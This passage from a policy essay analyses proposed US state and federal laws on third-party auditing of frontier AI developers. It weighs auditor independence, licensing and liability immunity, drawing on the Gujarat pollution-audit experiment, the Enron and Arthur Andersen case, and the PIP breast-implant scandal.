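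The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no such standards yet. The version that passed its first chamber in the Illinois General Assembly does not license auditors or require a developer to explain why it replaced one. A developer that dislikes its first report could therefore look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

#### California's two laws

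Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it would include a voluntary audit of compliance with SB 53. The final text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), imposes these limits on registered auditors:

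- They may not have an interest or relationship likely to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- They may not audit a system or control that they designed or ran themselves.
- They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

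An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Under the final text, an auditor could start negotiating for a job there days after finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants are exempt from the Act's independence rules if they follow the standards of their own profession.

The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the Act. The statement does not certify the findings. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. It goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

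SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for more specialised auditors, called independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name for its licensed assessors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge market rates to the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on any change in funding that affects their independence.

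The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the early text created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim would have had to disprove. Under the final version, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives a developer some reason to volunteer, because a good audit may help it in court, but a jury can still decide that the audit was poor.

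#### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of review. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months.

The organisation's lead partner would have to certify that:

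- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the organisation was qualified to do the work;
- it is free from conflicts of interest, which the Under Secretary would define by regulation;
- the assessment followed the Under Secretary's rules.

The certification has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", so a partner would vouch for the completeness of a report on a system that nobody fully understands. But the bill prohibits only *knowing* misrepresentations by the organisation, and section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for assessors. A partner who lied could be prosecuted under the general law on false statements to the government, while carelessness would mainly put the organisation's licence at risk.

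| Text | Who needs an audit | What the auditor judges | What the auditor signs for | Rule on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | The results | Not tied to results |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | That the audit followed the Act | Reasonable pay allowed |
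| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system or model | No signature specified | Market rates, not tied to results |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Large developers, yearly | Compliance with the developer's framework | The results | Not tied to results |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Very large developers, at least every six months | Whether safeguards are adequate | Accuracy, completeness, qualification, independence and compliance with the rules | Left to regulation |

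A ban on paying auditors by result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor next time. As long as the developer chooses the auditor, every auditor knows that a clean report is more likely to keep the client.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them.

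Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

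- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same chimneys and pipes again. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, part of the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

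The researchers also took their own measurements at plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, and not simply that Gujarat's auditors were dishonest.

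Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the ordinary system, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. The state later adopted random assignment for its audits.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to make site visits.

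Back-checks would work for some AI claims. A second team could run the same tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is close to a back-check. But whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, unlike the amount of dust a chimney emits. Two competent assessors could disagree, and a regulator could not easily tell whether either had been dishonest.

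The bill does not include random assignment or central payment. The Under Secretary might be able to introduce them through the conflict-of-interest rules, but a developer could object that the bill lets it "retain" an organisation of its choice.

### What the threat of losing a licence rewards

The bill relies on licensing to keep assessors honest. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to require that an organisation lose its licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable control of catastrophic risk. The organisation could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

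Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of verification and campaigns for it, expects competing organisations to improve their methods because the government can revoke a licence when their work "does not hold up in the field". Whether they do depends on what an assessor would lose by giving a warning and what it would lose by keeping quiet.

Suppose an assessor finds a possible weakness. If it says nothing, it loses its licence if the model really does fall short and the Under Secretary finds out. If it warns, it protects its licence but may lose the client. An assessor that cares only about money warns when

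q × r > s × d

where q is the chance that the model falls short, r is the chance that the Under Secretary finds out, s is the client's share of the assessor's future profits, and d is the amount by which a warning raises the chance that the client leaves. The size of the profits drops out, because losing the licence costs all of them and losing the client costs the share s.

If a warning makes a client 25 percentage points more likely to leave, the assessor warns when it thinks the chance of a shortfall is above these levels:

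| Number of equally valuable clients | Under Secretary finds every shortfall | Under Secretary finds one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 5% | 25% |
| Two | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| One | 25% | Never warns |

So the same rule can produce early warnings or leniency. An assessor with several clients and a regulator that checks often would warn about a 10 percent chance of a shortfall, which seems right when the danger is a catastrophe. But an assessor with one client and a regulator that rarely checks would stay silent even if it were certain of a shortfall.

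The rule could also produce too many warnings. An assessor keeps its licence only if it identified the failure that later mattered, so it has a reason to mention every weakness it can think of. An unranked list of 80 criticisms would protect the assessor, but the Under Secretary would not know which ones to worry about. The assessor also benefits from recommending more than the developer can do. If the developer carries out 70 of 80 recommendations and the model still falls short, the assessor can try to blame the failure on the other ten.

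The bill limits this tactic to some extent. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer has to describe how it will respond, and the assessor then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The assessor can't avoid the question by pointing to its long list. But the developer will also press hardest for a yes at this point, since refusing could lead to an emergency order against the model. A regulator could improve the reports by requiring assessors to rank their findings, and by counting a warning only if the assessor had described the weakness as serious.

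Assessors would also be tempted to delay confirming their own mistakes. Suppose an organisation approves a model's safeguards in January and realises in March that it missed a flaw. The bill requires a correction within seven days of that determination, but the organisation might lose its licence even if it meets the deadline, because the exception does not apply if the failure was due to a deficiency in its own assessment. It therefore has a reason to prolong its investigation instead of reaching a conclusion. An assessor that corrects itself before any harm occurs, and before anyone else finds the flaw, should probably keep its licence.

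### Whether assessors should be immune from lawsuits

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor could lose its licence but would be protected from most lawsuits over catastrophic risks. If such a risk materialised, nobody could sue a licensed organisation that had assessed the model, except over death or serious physical injury caused by the organisation's wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

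The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects companies such as vaccine makers during public-health emergencies. To meet that definition, an organisation must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no legal or factual justification, and despite a known or obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. An organisation that followed its statutory duties and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations would be protected as a matter of law. Victims could not demand its documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

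The exception does not cover damage to property. If a model shut down an electricity network and destroyed $3 billion of equipment without seriously hurting anyone, the network's owner could not sue the assessor, even if the assessor had lied. The immunity seems to apply only to disasters large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. If the bill is read literally, victims could sue the assessor for negligence over an accident that killed ten people but not over one that killed ten thousand.

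There are reasonable arguments for giving assessors some protection from liability. An assessor could never pay for a catastrophe, so unlimited liability would mostly threaten it with bankruptcy. Losing its licence could already put it out of business. Insurers reluctant to cover developers may be equally reluctant to cover their assessors. Without protection, cautious firms with money to lose might stay away and leave the work to firms with few assets. Fear of lawsuits could also make assessors write vague reports, which would be useless to a regulator.

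The arguments against this version seem stronger. A firm that could lose $100 million in assets has a reason to be careful, even if the damage would be far larger. That matters most when the threat to its licence is weak, for example because it is about to leave the market. Lawsuits also produce evidence, since plaintiffs can question witnesses and demand internal emails that a regulator might never ask for. And if the developer is bankrupt, immunity prevents victims from seeking compensation from the firm instead.

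A legislature could keep liability but limit the amount. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence. An AI law could set a cap high enough to be a serious loss for an assessor, require assessors to carry insurance up to that amount, and remove the cap for recklessness. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection than the bill's. Their version would depend on auditors following established best practices and would be designed to avoid a gap in liability.

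### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. Liability was already a threat to the firm. Earlier that year it had agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and a $7 million penalty to the SEC over its audits of Waste Management.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They considered its risky accounting, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in March Andersen removed him from his role in reviewing it.

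Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But Enron was the main client of David Duncan, the Houston partner who led the audit. In the formula above, s was tiny for Andersen and close to one for Duncan. So a large, diversified firm may still produce lenient reports if a partner's pay depends on a single client.

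As the SEC began investigating Enron in October 2001, Andersen's staff destroyed large quantities of documents. The Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. By then many clients had left, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's jury instructions had been wrong.

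Enron's investors eventually recovered about $7.2 billion, most of it from banks that had helped the company and little of it from Andersen. Liability had not prevented Andersen's bad audits, and it could not provide much compensation after the firm collapsed. The scandal's main legacy was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

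### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. To save money, it filled many of the implants with industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. European law required an outside body to check PIP's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

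TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. PIP went into liquidation that year, and a court later sent its founder to prison for fraud.

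With PIP bankrupt, thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a German woman's claim. In France, a Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to many of the claimants in that case.

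The possibility of being sued did not make TÜV Rheinland check carefully enough, perhaps because the law was unclear about what a careful certifier had to do. Liability was still valuable after the failure, because nobody else had enough money to compensate the women. Under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, they would probably have recovered nothing from the certifier, because announcing visits in advance may be negligent but is far less serious than wilful misconduct.

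The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to let auditors read test logs directly from its servers, without being told which ones they will open. The Illinois law and the federal bill both give auditors a right to information, but neither expressly requires surprise checks. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet technically feasible, so any auditor who signs a report today relies to some extent on what the developer chose to show.

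### A market with a handful of clients

Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors among hundreds of plants, but perhaps five companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. If three organisations obtained licences to assess them, each would have one or two clients, and losing a client could put an assessor out of business. Assessors would then be near the bottom of the table above, where the threat of revocation is least effective.

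One response is to make s smaller by encouraging assessors to earn money elsewhere, such as by auditing smaller developers or testing the security of banks. Large accounting firms already have many other clients, and AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the market. But they might hope to sell tax advice or consulting to the developers they assess, so the law would need a ban like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms would also need to hire people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers.

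It may be easier to reduce d, the effect of a warning on the chance of losing the client. If the Under Secretary appointed each assessor for a fixed three-year term, and only the Under Secretary could end it early, a developer could do little to punish an assessor for a warning. Suppose this cut d from 25 percentage points to two. Then even an assessor with a single client, under a regulator that finds only one shortfall in five, would go from never warning to warning whenever it saw at least a 10 percent chance of a problem.

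Having the government assign assessors could work even with five developers and three assessors, because the main benefit is that developers don't choose their own. Congress could fund the assessments by adding their cost to the fees that the bill already charges large developers to cover registration. With fixed terms, a developer might be stuck with an incompetent assessor for three years, so it should be able to ask the Under Secretary for a replacement. The developer should give its reasons, and the assessor should be able to respond to them.

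The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker when there are few assessors. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes. The Justice Department chose not to try to convict the firm and settled for $456 million. Many observers thought the department feared reducing the four remaining large accounting firms to three. An Under Secretary with three licensed assessors would face the same difficulty. Revoking one licence could leave two developers without an assessment because the other assessors had no time to take them on.

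The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal a shortage of assessors but would not fix it. The bill makes licence revocation mandatory once the Under Secretary finds that an assessor's models fell short, so an official who wants to keep the assessor in business may avoid making that finding. Milder penalties would be easier to use, such as fining the organisation, assigning its client to another, or barring the partner who signed the report.
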